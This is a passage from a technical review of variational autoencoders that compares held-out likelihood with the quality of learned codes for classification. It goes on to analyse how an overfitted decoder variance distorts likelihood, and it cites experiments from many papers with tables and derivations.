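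| Fashion-MNIST | convHVAE, VampPrior | 227.61 | 224.77 | 81% | 78% |
| Fashion-MNIST | PixelHVAE, standard | 243.95 | 224.65 | 71% | 76% |
| Fashion-MNIST | PixelHVAE, VampPrior | 224.94 | 224.02 | 79% | 77% |

The VAE has the better likelihood in all eight comparisons, and MIM has the better accuracy in seven. With the VampPrior, MIM learns better codes with only slightly worse likelihood. On MNIST with the PixelHVAE, the VAE's likelihood is 0.44 nats better, but the accuracy from its codes is 15 percentage points lower.

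The pattern on MNIST is similar among the VAEs alone. Their likelihood improves by a total of 1.9 nats from the first row to the fourth, while accuracy falls from 92% to 81%. The drop occurs with the autoregressive decoder, which relies less on the code. On Fashion-MNIST, the four VAEs differ by at most 1.4 nats and two percentage points, with no clear trend.

The exception is the PixelHVAE with a standard prior on Fashion-MNIST, where MIM does worse on both likelihood and accuracy. The poor fit between prior and codes would account for the 19-nat gap in this row, but Livne and colleagues do not explain the lower accuracy. The prior may explain that too, because switching to the VampPrior raises MIM's accuracy from 71% to 79% with the same architecture and data.

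Livne and colleagues attribute the better accuracies to higher mutual information. They could not reliably measure it for full images, so they ran two smaller experiments where they could estimate it. In one, the classifier had to identify which of five Gaussian clusters a point in a plane came from. In the other, they reduced Fashion-MNIST to 20 dimensions, which kept 78.5% of its variance. In both experiments the VAE had the better likelihood, but MIM's codes held more information and generally gave better classification, except when the codes for the reduced Fashion-MNIST images had very few dimensions.

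Evaluating with k-NN may overstate MIM's advantage, because MIM's objective directly favours the compact groups that k-NN classifies well. The gap might have been smaller with a linear probe.

### A minimum rate with the ordinary ELBO

If codes classify better when they hold more information, one could guarantee them a minimum amount of information and otherwise train on the ELBO as usual. *Preventing posterior collapse with δ-VAEs* (Razavi, van den Oord and colleagues, 2019) does this by choosing a prior that the encoder can never match.

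Their encoder produces a separate code vector for each row of the image. Under the prior, each component of a row's code is correlated with the same component for the previous row, with correlation $\alpha$. The encoder outputs the rows' codes independently of one another, so its distribution cannot equal the prior for any image. The rate then has a floor, in nats:

$$R \ge \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\Big[(n-2)\ln(1+\alpha_k^2) - \ln(1-\alpha_k^2)\Big]$$

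Here $n$ is the number of rows and $k$ indexes the components of a row's code. For a 32-row image, one component with $\alpha = 0.5$ guarantees about 3.5 nats, and one with $\alpha = 0.9$ guarantees about 9.7. Without the floor, the rate in these models fell below $10^{-8}$ bits per dimension within a few thousand training steps and never recovered.

The floor guarantees a minimum amount of information but does not control what that information is about. To influence this, Razavi and colleagues computed each row's code from only the current and later parts of the image. The autoregressive decoder already has access to the earlier pixels, so encoding information about them would waste capacity. Information about later pixels adds to the KL term only once and can improve many predictions.

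On CIFAR-10, the best of these models reached 2.83 bits per dimension, the same as their autoregressive decoder trained without a code. Linear probe accuracy generally rose with the rate, but it did not reliably improve with likelihood. The highest accuracy, 68%, came from a model whose code held 92 bits per image.

The cleanest comparison is between two models with the same target rate. One used the row-to-row correlation, while the other had an ordinary Gaussian prior with no correlation and kept its rate up by constraining the mean and variance that the encoder could output.

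| Model | Negative ELBO (bits per dimension) | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent codes | 3.08 | 66% |
| Correlated prior | 3.02 | 65% |

The gap of 0.06 bits per dimension is about 184 bits per image, twice the information in the code that gave 68% accuracy. The better likelihood did not improve accuracy, since Razavi and colleagues do not report the spread across training runs for this pair and the one-point difference is best treated as a tie.

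### Equal rates, unequal codes

The rate limits how much a code can say about the label, but models with the same rate can still differ widely in accuracy. Seybold, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Decoders*, tested this by giving a VAE a second decoder during training. The training objective, which they maximise, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x\mid z) + \lambda \log p'(x\mid z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

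The main decoder $p$ is a PixelCNN, an autoregressive network. The auxiliary decoder $p'$ usually predicts every pixel independently from the code, so it can predict them well only if the code describes the image. The auxiliary decoder is discarded after training, which leaves a model with the same architecture as a plain PixelCNN VAE, and its ELBO keeps its usual meaning.

They compared this design with plain PixelCNN and pixel-independent decoders. All three models used the same encoder design and a learned prior. For each dataset and decoder, they reported the model with the highest accuracy among those with a rate below 10 nats. The accuracies below are for a linear probe and a small neural network with two hidden layers. The "Binary MNIST" rows use images thresholded to black and white, while the MNIST rows use 256 grey levels.

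| Data | Decoder | Negative ELBO (nats) | Rate (nats) | Linear probe | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary MNIST | PixelCNN | 60.6 | 8.0 | 39% | 58% |
| Binary MNIST | Pixel-independent | 130.4 | 7.0 | 62% | 82% |
| Binary MNIST | PixelCNN, auxiliary in training | 56.4 | 7.9 | 70% | 92% |
| MNIST | PixelCNN | 560.1 | 7.3 | 27% | 42% |
| MNIST | Pixel-independent | 891.6 | 7.9 | 51% | 79% |
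| MNIST | PixelCNN, auxiliary in training | 564.6 | 9.8 | 58% | 88% |
| Fashion-MNIST | PixelCNN | 1492.2 | 8.2 | 52% | 78% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Pixel-independent | 1995.3 | 9.3 | 54% | 71% |
| Fashion-MNIST | PixelCNN, auxiliary in training | 1495.1 | 8.8 | 47% | 72% |

On binary MNIST, the pixel-independent decoder is 70 nats worse than the plain PixelCNN, but its codes are far better for classification. Adding the auxiliary decoder to the PixelCNN improves likelihood by 4 nats and also improves accuracy. Part of the likelihood gain arises because the plain PixelCNN ignored its code at $\beta = 1$, so its most accurate version was trained at $\beta = 0.1$, which does not optimise the ELBO. Seybold and colleagues note that their autoregressive models all score near 56 nats on this dataset. On grey-level MNIST, the auxiliary decoder worsens likelihood by 4.5 nats but more than doubles both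 accuracies.

On Fashion-MNIST, by contrast, the plain PixelCNN kept using its code with some training settings, and with those settings the auxiliary decoder brought no gain on either score. Seybold and colleagues then enlarged the PixelCNN, which improved its negative ELBO by 19 nats, to 1473.3. Its linear probe accuracy fell from 52% to 30%, and the small network's accuracy fell from 78% to 49%. The larger model fitted in memory only with smaller training batches, and with those batches it largely stopped using its code. The rate dropped from 8.2 to 4.1 nats. Results varied a lot across the three training runs, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points for the small network.

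They also compared the auxiliary decoder with other remedies for posterior collapse, again on binary MNIST with the same architecture. KL annealing gradually raises the weight on the rate during training. Free bits does not penalise the rate below a threshold. The penalty method pushes the rate towards a chosen target.

| Training method | Rate (nats) | Small-network accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ELBO | 0.97 | 14% |
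| $\beta = 0.1$ | 31.67 | 93% |
| Auxiliary decoder | 8.13 | 92% |
| KL annealing | 9.16 | 92% |
| Free bits | 10.16 | 81% |
| Penalty towards a target rate | 10.04 | 53% |

Four of the methods have rates between 8 and 10 nats, several times the 2.3 nats needed to encode a digit label, but their accuracies range from 53% to 92%. Setting a target rate worked in Alemi and colleagues' test with a hidden binary variable because that variable was the only information worth storing. A digit image contains much other information that could be stored, and the penalty does not favor the class over the rest.

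What the auxiliary decoder has to predict matters just as much. Seybold and colleagues compared the pixel-by-pixel target, which gave 94% accuracy, with three others. Accuracy was 91% when the decoder predicted changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels, and 82% when it predicted the brightness values in each row and column. It was 50% when the decoder predicted a histogram of brightness over the whole image, no better than the 58% without any auxiliary decoder. All of these models had rates between 8 and 10 nats. A classifier trained directly on the histograms recognised only 32% of digits, so a code can describe the histogram while containing little information about the digit. Training a classifier on a possible target is a useful way to choose one, but it needs labels.

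In a last experiment, they switched off the auxiliary decoder partway through training and continued on the ordinary ELBO. The models kept using their codes and ended up with different rates but similar ELBOs, depending on when the switch came. This fits the theory that many equally good solutions lie along a line of constant ELBO, and it means that early training can determine which one a model reaches.

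### Where the depth goes

*Degeneration in VAE* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2018) varied the depth of the encoder and decoder on MNIST. Both networks used fully connected layers of 500 units, with a 50-number code, and a support vector machine (SVM) classified the codes. The shallow VAE had one hidden layer in each network and reached 84.2% accuracy. In the deep versions, each deepened network had 11 hidden layers.

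| Model | NLL (nats) | SVM accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Deep encoder, shallow decoder | 91.13 | 93.5% |
| Shallow encoder, deep decoder | 81.59 | 71.2% |
| Both deep | 206.09 | 11.4% |
| Both deep, with skip connections | 80.19 | 95.9% |

Moving the extra layers from the encoder to the decoder improves the likelihood by 9.5 nats but lowers accuracy by 22 percentage points. When both networks are deep, training fails. Accuracy is then 11.35%, which is the share of 1s in the MNIST test set and so the score of a classifier that always answers "1".

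Skip connections, which add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one, give the best result on both scores. Zheng and colleagues explain this with Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the fit of a distribution depends on its parameters. The average across layers fell as their plain networks got deeper, but stayed near the shallow model's level when they added skip connections. Deepening either the encoder or the decoder reduced Fisher information mainly in the other.

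The measurements are better evidence than the accompanying proof that deeper layers must lose information, because the proof wrongly equates one step of gradient descent with the derivative of one layer's parameters with respect to another's.

Zheng and colleagues also combined skip connections with other designs, and one set of three models had some of the closest likelihoods in these experiments. PixelVAE, which has an autoregressive decoder, scored 79.48 nats and 51.5% accuracy. Adding skip connections gave 79.35 nats and 77.8%, and adding the VampPrior as well gave 79.26 nats and 97.8%. Across the three models, likelihood improved by 0.22 nats while accuracy nearly doubled. Both scores improved at each step, but the change in likelihood did not predict the size of the change in accuracy.

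### Sentences

VAEs for text are especially prone to collapse because their decoders are language models, which predict well without a code. Wu, Wang and Wang (2020), in *On the Encoder-Decoder Incompatibility in Variational Text Modeling and Beyond*, trained a VAE alongside a deterministic autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds a sentence without random sampling. The two models share an encoder, and a matching loss pulls the signal entering the VAE's decoder towards the autoencoder's corresponding signal, which carries much more information about the sentence.

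On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, raising the weight on the matching loss makes the code carry more information about the input but barely changes the likelihood. BLEU-1 measures how many words of the original sentence reappear in the reconstruction, and higher is better.

| Model | NLL (nats) | Rate (nats) | Estimated mutual information | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
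| Plain VAE | 103.6 | 8.6 | 10.48 | 23.2 |
| Matching weight 0.1 | 103.1 | 9.5 | 11.99 | 23.4 |
| Matching weight 1 | 103.3 | 10.7 | 14.32 | 24.0 |
| Matching weight 5 | 103.7 | 16.1 | 32.78 | 26.5 |

The mutual information estimates cannot be right, because they exceed the rate in every row, by a factor of two in the last. They triple between the first row and the last, while the fit worsens by 0.1 nats. The rate is the safer guide. It nearly doubles, and the better reconstructions confirm that the codes hold more about the sentences.

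On a set of Yelp reviews, the heaviest matching weight improved the NLL from 193.7 to 191.5 and raised the rate from 7.2 to 12.8 nats. But when Wu and colleagues measured the mismatch by ordinary squared distance instead of the kernel function used for the table, a weight of 5 raised the Penn Treebank rate to 33.3 nats and worsened the NLL to 108.9.

Two other models from Wu and colleagues, a VAE whose codes lie on a sphere and a VAE with ordinary Gaussian codes, both scored 103.6 nats on the Penn Treebank, with rates of 2.0 and 8.6 respectively. Wu and colleagues did not train classifiers on any of these codes, so the results show how much information the codes contain but not how useful they are for another task.

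### Improving both scores at once

Most of these experiments change how much the model relies on its code, which may raise or lower the likelihood. *MAE* (Ma, Zhou and Hovy, 2019) improves both likelihood and downstream accuracy. It starts from the model of Chen and colleagues, whose autoregressive decoder sees only a window of nearby pixels, and adds two losses on the encoder's output.

Both losses use the KL divergence between the code distributions of two random images, which is large when the encoder describes the images very differently. The first loss pushes this divergence up for every component of the code, so that no component stays uninformative. The second is the standard deviation of the divergence across pairs of images. Keeping it small spreads the codes evenly and prevents them from splitting into small isolated groups. Ma and colleagues prove that the average divergence between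 pairs equals the mutual information between image and code plus a second KL term, the reverse of the one that defines mutual information. Raising the average divergence therefore serves much the same purpose as MIM's objective, and it is far easier to compute.

They compared three models on binary MNIST. The first has a decoder that predicts each pixel independently, the second is their version of Chen and colleagues' model, and the third adds the two losses to that model. The k-NN classifier uses 10 neighbours.

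| Model | Negative ELBO (nats) | NLL (nats) | k-NN accuracy | Linear probe | Linear probe, 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-independent decoder | 81.42 | 79.28 | 98.1% | 97.4% | 84.6% |
| Local autoregressive decoder | 78.62 | 78.26 | 95.6% | 96.1% | 86.4% |
| Local decoder with added losses | 78.94 | 77.98 | 98.2% | 98.4% | 91.5% |

The added losses improve the NLL by 0.28 nats and every accuracy by between two and five percentage points. All five combinations of weights for which Ma and colleagues report accuracies beat the local decoder on both NLL and accuracy. But too much weight on even spacing does harm. In one such setting, the rate fell to 8.4 nats and the NLL rose to 78.36, which is worse than with no added losses. On CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues improved the likelihood slightly, from 2.98 to between 2.95 and 2.97 bits per dimension, but did not test a classifier.

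The choice between ELBO and NLL changes the ranking here. The ELBO is 0.32 nats better for the local decoder without the added losses, but the NLL, which Ma and colleagues estimated with 4,096 random codes per image, is better for the model with them. The added losses pull the encoder away from the best approximation to the true distribution of codes, so the bound becomes looser even as the model improves. Many of the comparisons above use only the ELBO, so any differences of a few tenths of a nat in them could reverse under a better estimate.

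The evidence for local decoders is weaker when the models have no added losses. Replacing independent pixels with a local autoregressive decoder improves the NLL by a nat but lowers accuracy when all the labels are used, by 2.5 percentage points for k-NN and 1.3 for the linear probe. With only 100 labels, the linear probe does slightly better on the local decoder's codes and k-NN slightly worse.

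A recent theoretical study suggests why VAEs need such help to keep classes apart. Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation*, analyses a simplified VAE in which every image of a class is identical and the decoder is optimal. For two classes with images $a_1$ and $a_2$, what matters is the quantity

$$R_{12} = \frac{\|a_1 - a_2\|^2}{8\beta\sigma^2}$$

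where $\sigma^2$ is the decoder variance. (This is not the rate.) With two equally common classes and a one-number code, the classes get separate codes only if $R_{12}$ exceeds 1/2. Below that, the encoder gives both the same distribution and the code collapses. Above it, the gap between the classes, measured in units of their spread, grows only with the logarithm of $R_{12}$. The labels do not enter the formula, so a VAE separates classes that differ in many pixels and may merge classes that differ in a few, however important the distinction is to a user.

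Kalinin tested the theory on a VAE trained on handwritten 0s and 1s. As predicted, stronger regularisation nearly closed the gap between the two classes. But the transition between them, measured from the encoder's means, narrowed instead of widening, so the theory's simplified model captures the merging better than the detailed geometry.

Suppose two classes differ by 0.5 in each of 10 pixels. With $\beta = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$, $R_{12}$ is 0.31 and the classes merge. Lowering $\sigma$ to 0.5 raises $R_{12}$ to 1.25 and the classes separate, although the images and the networks are the same.

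## When the decoder's output variance overfits

In Kalinin's formula, the designer chooses the decoder variance. Many models learn it from the data instead, and a learned variance can overfit the training images. The held-out likelihood can then drop by hundreds of nats while the encoder still produces the same codes.

### The best variance for a given reconstruction

Take a Gaussian decoder that predicts a mean for every pixel and a single variance $\sigma^2$ for all of them. Let $s$ be the mean squared error of the predicted means. Averaged over pixels and images, the cost in nats per dimension is

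$$\ell(\sigma^2) = \frac{s}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln\sigma^2 + \frac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi$$

The derivative with respect to $\sigma^2$ is zero at $\sigma^2 = s$, so for a fixed mean the best variance equals the mean squared error. Training pushes the variance towards the error on the training images, but the error on new images is usually larger. Let $r$ be the held-out error divided by the variance. Compared with the best variance for the held-out images, the model loses

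$$\frac{1}{2}\,(r - 1 - \ln r)\ \text{nats per dimension}$$

Suppose the training error is 0.01, the held-out error is 0.04, and the fitted variance is 0.01. Then $r = 4$, and the overfitted variance adds ½(4 − 1 − ln 4) ≈ 0.81 nats per dimension to the held-out negative log-likelihood. The total is 0.62 nats per dimension, compared with −0.19 for a variance of 0.04. On a 784-pixel image, the difference is about 630 nats. Both versions have the same encoder and predicted means, so their codes, reconstructions and probe accuracy are identical.

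| Held-out error ÷ variance | Loss per dimension (nats) | Loss on a 784-pixel image (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.002 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.047 | 37 |
| 2 | 0.153 | 120 |
| 4 | 0.807 | 633 |
| 10 | 3.35 | 2,625 |

Even a held-out error 10% above the variance lowers the log-likelihood by 2 nats per image, nearly the amount of information in a digit's label. Overestimating the variance does less harm than underestimating it. A variance four times too large lowers the log-likelihood by 0.32 nats per dimension, compared with 0.81 for one four times too small.

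Decoders that output a separate variance for each pixel are more prone to this overfitting, because a few pixels can cause most of the loss in likelihood. If the decoder predicts $\sigma = 0.01$ for a pixel and its mean is off by 0.1, then $r$ is 100 and that pixel alone loses 47 nats. In principle the decoder could avoid this by predicting a large variance wherever it has seen little data. *Laplacian Autoencoders for Learning Stochastic Representations* (2022) illustrates this with a mixture of Gaussians whose means and weights stay fixed. Maximising the likelihood shrinks the variance of the component near the training data and widens the components far from it. But a Gaussian VAE in the same work did not learn this pattern, even though the pattern maximises the likelihood.

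### An unbounded likelihood

A decoder that reproduces its training images exactly has $s = 0$, and its training NLL then falls without limit as the variance shrinks. Mattei and Frellsen (2018), in *Leveraging the Exact Likelihood of Deep Latent Variable Models*, prove that even a very weak decoder can reach an infinite likelihood. Theirs needs only one hidden unit:

1. The decoder predicts the same mean for every code, namely one training image $x_i$.
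2. Its variance is $\exp(\alpha\tanh(\alpha\,w^\top z) - \alpha)$, where $w$ is any fixed direction in the space of codes and $\alpha$ is a number that keeps growing.
3. For codes with $w^\top z < 0$ the variance approaches zero, and for codes with $w^\top z > 0$ it approaches 1.

The prior gives both kinds of code a positive probability. The first kind makes the density at $x_i$ grow without limit, while the second keeps the density at every other training image above a fixed positive value. The total log-likelihood therefore goes to infinity. The model is useless as a generator because its density has a single peak at $x_i$ and depends only on the distance from $x_i$.

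It is also useless for representation, because the predicted mean ignores the code and the code can therefore hold almost nothing about the image. The theorem shows only that a training likelihood can be meaningless. The conclusion that a model can have good features despite a bad held-out score comes from the calculation above, where the mean and the encoder stay fixed.

Mattei and Frellsen also checked whether the problem arises in ordinary training. They trained two models on Frey Faces, a small set of photographs of one man's face, with five-dimensional codes and a decoder with 200 hidden units. One model was unconstrained, and the other had a minimum output variance of $2^{-4}$. The unconstrained model's ELBO appeared to diverge, and the model generalised worse and worse. A minimum variance $\xi$ caps the log-likelihood per dimension at $-\frac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\xi)$, which is 0.47 nats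 for the constrained model.

This problem doesn't affect models of black-and-white images, including the VAEs compared on binary MNIST. Their decoders output probabilities, which never exceed 1, so the log-likelihood can't exceed zero. Adding uniform noise to whole-number pixel values, as Theis and colleagues recommend, gives similar protection.

*Deep Quantile Regression for Uncertainty Estimation in Unsupervised and Supervised Lesion Detection* (2021) calls the general problem variance shrinkage and links it to model capacity. Once a VAE is flexible enough to reconstruct well, training pushes the decoder's variance towards zero. The variance is therefore most likely to overfit in large models trained on small datasets, where training error can fall far below held-out error.

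### Do the features survive in practice?

A probe does not take $\sigma^2$ as input, so changing the variance alone cannot change its accuracy. During training, however, the encoder keeps changing while the variance shrinks. A direct test would be to train a Gaussian VAE with a learned variance well past its best held-out NLL, and plot NLL and probe accuracy at regular intervals. No controlled study of this kind appears to exist, so the claim that features stay useful despite variance overfitting in joint training rests on the mechanism and on indirect evidence.

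Some of that evidence shows that overfitting hurts likelihood more than other scores. *Estimating Spectrum-Free Information Bounds for Generative Surrogates Beyond Conditional Collapse* (2026) tracked the training of a mixture-density network, which predicts the parameters of a mixture of Gaussians over four variables. Validation NLL was best at epoch 38 and worsened by 0.046 nats, or 1.53%, over the next 62 epochs. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a predicted distribution with the value that occurred, worsened by only 0.18%. Two other random seeds gave the same pattern. The percentages are not directly comparable, because the NLL has no natural zero and covers all four variables jointly, while the CRPS here is an average over single variables. Neither score measures feature quality, so this supports only the first half of the claim.

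*All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2024) supports the second half. It trained Glow, a normalising flow, for 26 epochs on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labelled attributes, and fitted linear probes for ten attributes to the frozen codes at several points in training. Probe accuracy had begun to level off for all ten by epoch 6, and it changed little after the first epoch for smiling and for attributes correlated with gender. The study proposes that later epochs mainly improve the decoder while the representation stays roughly fixed. This is hard to reconcile with how a flow works, because its decoder is the inverse of its encoder and neither can change alone. The study gives no likelihood curve to compare with probe accuracy, and a flow has no decoder variance to overfit, so the result shows only that features can settle early.

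Livne and colleagues used Gaussian decoders that output both mean and variance in the two small experiments where the VAE had the better NLL and MIM generally had the better classification accuracy. On the reduced Fashion-MNIST images, the two models also had similar reconstruction errors on test data, so NLL, classification accuracy and reconstruction error can each give a different comparison of two Gaussian models. The decoder's variance may not be the cause, since MIM's codes also fit the prior badly.

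*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) found a similar separation in an autoregressive language model with a billion parameters, trained for 64 passes over 1.5 billion tokens. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions kept improving after the NLL on validation text had started to get worse. The separation is easier to explain here because a multiple-choice answer depends only on which option is more probable, while the NLL depends on the absolute probability of a text. The gap between the average NLL of the wrong options and that of the right one kept growing as the model overfit.

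A shared decoder variance behaves the same way. Shrinking it divides every squared error by the same smaller number, which makes the errors larger but keeps their order. If a decoder predicts one mean image for each class, the class with the smallest error therefore has the highest likelihood at any variance.

Overfitting can also lower accuracy. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) used diffusion models as generative classifiers. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, overfitting raised the validation loss and lowered accuracy. On CelebA, validation loss and accuracy were also highly correlated. A variance shared by all classes would rescale their scores alike without changing which class scores highest, so the model's denoising predictions had probably become worse. A probe on the features might have lost less accuracy.

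Features can also get worse while the held-out fit improves, even when the decoder's variance does not overfit. *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026) compared masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, with autoencoders that see the whole image. In the unmasked versions, linear-probe accuracy peaked early, at epoch 16 for a convolutional network and after six epochs for a Transformer, but the reconstruction error on held-out images continued to fall. A Gaussian decoder with a well-fitted variance has a distortion of $\frac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e\,s)$ per dimension, where $s$ is the mean squared reconstruction error, so its distortion would have kept falling as the features got worse.

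### Why joint training can change the code

The calculation with a fixed encoder leaves out the most important complication, that in joint training the variance also sets the price of information in the code. For an image with $D$ dimensions and rate $R$, the negative ELBO is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{D}{2\sigma^2}\,s + D\ln\sigma + R$$

If the variance is fixed, multiplying this expression by $\sigma^2$ does not change which networks minimise it, so they also minimise $\frac{D}{2}s + \sigma^2 R$. A model with unit variance and a weight $\beta$ on the rate minimises $\frac{D}{2}s + \beta R$, so the two models are the same when $\sigma^2 = \beta$. Kim and Lee (2024), in *Beta-Sigma VAE*, give the general rule that a VAE with variance $C$ and weight $\beta$ trains like an ordinary VAE with variance $\beta C$, apart from a constant factor in the gradients. *Simple and Effective VAE Training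 with Calibrated Decoders* states the relation as $\sigma^2 = \beta/2$, which corresponds to $C = \frac{1}{2}$, but its formula for the weighted objective has unit variance and therefore gives $\sigma^2 = \beta$.

This equivalence makes many published likelihoods hard to interpret. If a trained network has a mean squared error of 0.01 per pixel, computing its likelihood with a variance of ½ instead of 0.01 lowers the log-likelihood of a 784-pixel image by about 1,150 nats. Kim and Lee found that VAE studies with similar-looking images often report log-likelihoods anywhere from $-10^6$ to $10^6$.

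Pixel scaling has the same effect. If a designer uses pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 and keeps the variance at 1, every squared error grows by a factor of 65,025, which amounts to dividing $\beta$ by 65,025. The encoder then learns a very different code from the same data.

A learned variance follows the training error $s$, and substituting $\sigma^2 = s$ turns the objective into $\frac{D}{2}\ln s + R$. One more nat of rate then improves the objective if it reduces the squared error by more than a fraction $2/D$, or 0.26% for 784 pixels. With the variance fixed at 1, the error would have to fall by more than 0.0026 in absolute terms, which is a quarter of an error of 0.01. A learned variance therefore leads the model to put much more information in the code once the reconstructions are good.

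In the first example, the variance fell from 0.04, which suits new images, to 0.01, which suits the training images. In joint training, that is like cutting $\beta$ to a quarter of its value. The encoder would then store more detail, which might help a probe or might fill the code with peculiarities of the training images. Overfitting the variance could therefore also change the representation.

A variance that is too large can instead cause posterior collapse. In a linear VAE, where both networks are single matrix multiplications, the threshold is exactly $\sigma^2$, and a component of the code is worth using only if the data's variance along its direction is larger. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (2019) reports that on MNIST, adding components beyond the 50th improved the likelihood until there were about 200, after which adding more reduced it. The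 threshold predicts a pattern like this if $\sigma^2$ stays fixed while the added components capture less and less variation.

Maximizing the ELBO can give the wrong variance even without overfitting. *Failure Modes of Variational Autoencoders and Their Effects on Downstream Tasks* (Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2020) proves that the best variance under the ELBO is the squared error averaged over codes sampled from the encoder. If the encoder approximates the true distribution of codes poorly, some of those codes do not explain the image. They raise the average error, so the variance is wrong even when the decoder's mean is exactly right.

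They tested this on synthetic points arranged in a spiral, with a true noise variance of 0.01. They got 0.014 when they trained the model with the true value and then computed the variance that maximises the ELBO, and 0.020 when they trained the variance jointly with the networks. Both estimates are too large, whereas overfitting makes the variance too small. A learned variance can therefore err in either direction, and the size of the error depends on the encoder as well as the decoder.

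Yacoby and colleagues also tested whether a better fit to the data improves performance on other tasks. They compared the VAE with an importance-weighted autoencoder, which gets a tighter bound on the likelihood by averaging over several codes per image. The importance-weighted autoencoder modelled the data better and avoided the VAE's problems on unsupervised tasks, but it did not beat the VAE on their semi-supervised tasks, where only some examples have labels. In some models, the data distributions for different labels became the same, so the label no longer affected what the model generated. The researchers conclude that a high test log-likelihood is not enough for good downstream performance.

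### Which network overfits

Several studies find that a VAE's encoder overfits more than its decoder, so a fall in held-out likelihood may reflect worse features and not only an overfit decoder variance. Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023) suggest in *A Note on Generalization in Variational Autoencoders* that this happens because the encoder receives the same images in every pass through the data, while the decoder receives a freshly drawn code each time and so rarely gets the same input twice.

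An overfitted encoder can hurt a representation directly. It tends to be less smooth, so a small change in an image may move its code a long way, and it may assign poor codes to images it has not seen. Xiao and colleagues use three gaps to measure the damage:

- The generalisation gap is the difference in ELBO between training and test images.
- The amortisation gap is the improvement in test ELBO when a program optimises the code distribution for each test image separately and does not rely on the encoder's output.
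- The robustness gap measures how much the reconstruction changes after a small, deliberately chosen change to the image.

The amortisation gap is the most useful of the three for this problem because it isolates the encoder. If separate optimisation recovers most of the lost ELBO, the encoder is the cause, and if it recovers little, the decoder is the more likely cause. None of the gaps uses labels, so a large amortisation gap may indicate a problem with the features but doesn't measure their quality.

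The random codes that protect the decoder from overfitting depend on the encoder's variance, which is separate from the decoder's. If the encoder's variance goes to zero, each image has one fixed code, and the decoder sees the same inputs in every pass. *Variance Constrained Autoencoding* (2020) trained several autoencoders on only 600 MNIST images and attributed the VAE's greater overfitting to this effect. It prevents this by fixing the amount of noise in the codes. Halving the noise level from 0.2 to 0.1 lowered its own model's training error from 22.2 to 17.0 but raised the test error from 42.0 to 47.4.

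*Hidden Talents of the Variational Autoencoder* (2017) shows that a very flexible decoder mean can also do harm by pushing the encoder's variance to zero around bad solutions. The code then acts as an index that selects the piece of the decoder matched to a particular training image. Such a decoder needs parameters in proportion to the size of the training set, which the paper describes as unrealistic for practical VAEs. It finds no comparable danger in a very flexible encoder.

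The two positions are compatible, since one is about solutions a decoder could reach in theory and the other is about what happens in ordinary training. Neither is enough to tell in advance which network is responsible for a measured drop in likelihood.

### Calibrated decoders and other remedies

*Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders* recommends one variance shared by all pixels and images. During training, it computes this variance on each batch as $\sigma^2 = s$, without gradient descent, and at test time it uses a running average over the training data. A single variance cannot overfit to individual images, so it is much safer than one variance per pixel. In the paper's experiments on images and video, per-pixel variances gave worse results and were prone to numerical instability. A lower limit of about 0.0025 on the standard deviation kept them stable, but the shared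 variance needed no such limit.

Calibration here means that the predicted spread matches the errors on the training images. With a training error of 0.01 and a held-out error of 0.04, the method would still choose a variance of 0.01 and lose 630 nats. It prevents the extreme blow-up and removes the need to tune $\beta$, and the study found the best sample quality at $\beta = 1$. However, it does not close a gap between training and held-out error.

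The method also requires summing the squared errors over pixels and the rate over components of the code, but common implementations average both. With 784 pixels and a 50-number code, averaging is the same as setting $\beta$ to 784/50 ≈ 16. Tuning can mask this in a fixed-variance model but not in a calibrated one.

Kim and Lee argue that fitting the variance does not replace the choice of $\beta$. The best variance maximises likelihood, but the best $\beta$ depends on the model's purpose, such as generating realistic samples. They therefore fit the variance analytically and keep $\beta$ as a separate setting. A researcher who wants good features could likewise choose $\beta$ by probe accuracy and still report a meaningful likelihood.

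A conditional VAE, which generates data to match a given input, needs the same balance. *Doubly Robust Conditional VAE via Decoder Calibration* estimates the variance and gradually increases the weight on the rate, so that the model learns an accurate variance without collapsing.

Other remedies aim to reduce the gap between training and held-out error directly. Xiao and colleagues trained VAEs on images generated by a diffusion model trained on the original training set. This reduced all three of their gaps, presumably because the encoder no longer saw the same images repeatedly. A diffusion model that had memorised its training images would not help in this way. Widening the layers next to the code also improved generalisation, while widening the other layers made it worse. Mattei and Frellsen stopped training the unconstrained Frey Faces model when its ELBO reached an upper bound they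 had computed from the data. On that dataset, this worked better than imposing their minimum variance.

Numerical failures need a different fix. *Re-parameterizing VAEs for stability* (2021) trained small VAEs on only ten CIFAR-10 images, with ten runs per setting. At the higher of two learning rates, all ten runs failed when the encoder computed its variance with a plain exponential, whichever of three variance formulas the decoder used. None failed when the encoder used either of two formulas that keep its variance from exploding. The decoder's variance formula mattered less. When a run crashes or diverges, the problem may be in the encoder's variance, even if people usually suspect the decoder's.

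### Finding the source of a drop in likelihood

When held-out NLL gets worse during training, refitting parts of the model can show whether the representation has also degraded. This requires two checkpoints, one from the best epoch and one from a later epoch, and starts with the part that takes the least compute to refit.

1. Split the held-out images into two halves. Refit the variance on one half and compute the NLL on the other, leaving all the other weights alone.
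2. If the NLL is still worse than at the best epoch, freeze the encoder, train a new decoder on its codes for the training images, and stop when the error on held-out images stops falling.
3. Train a probe on the codes from both versions and compare the accuracies.

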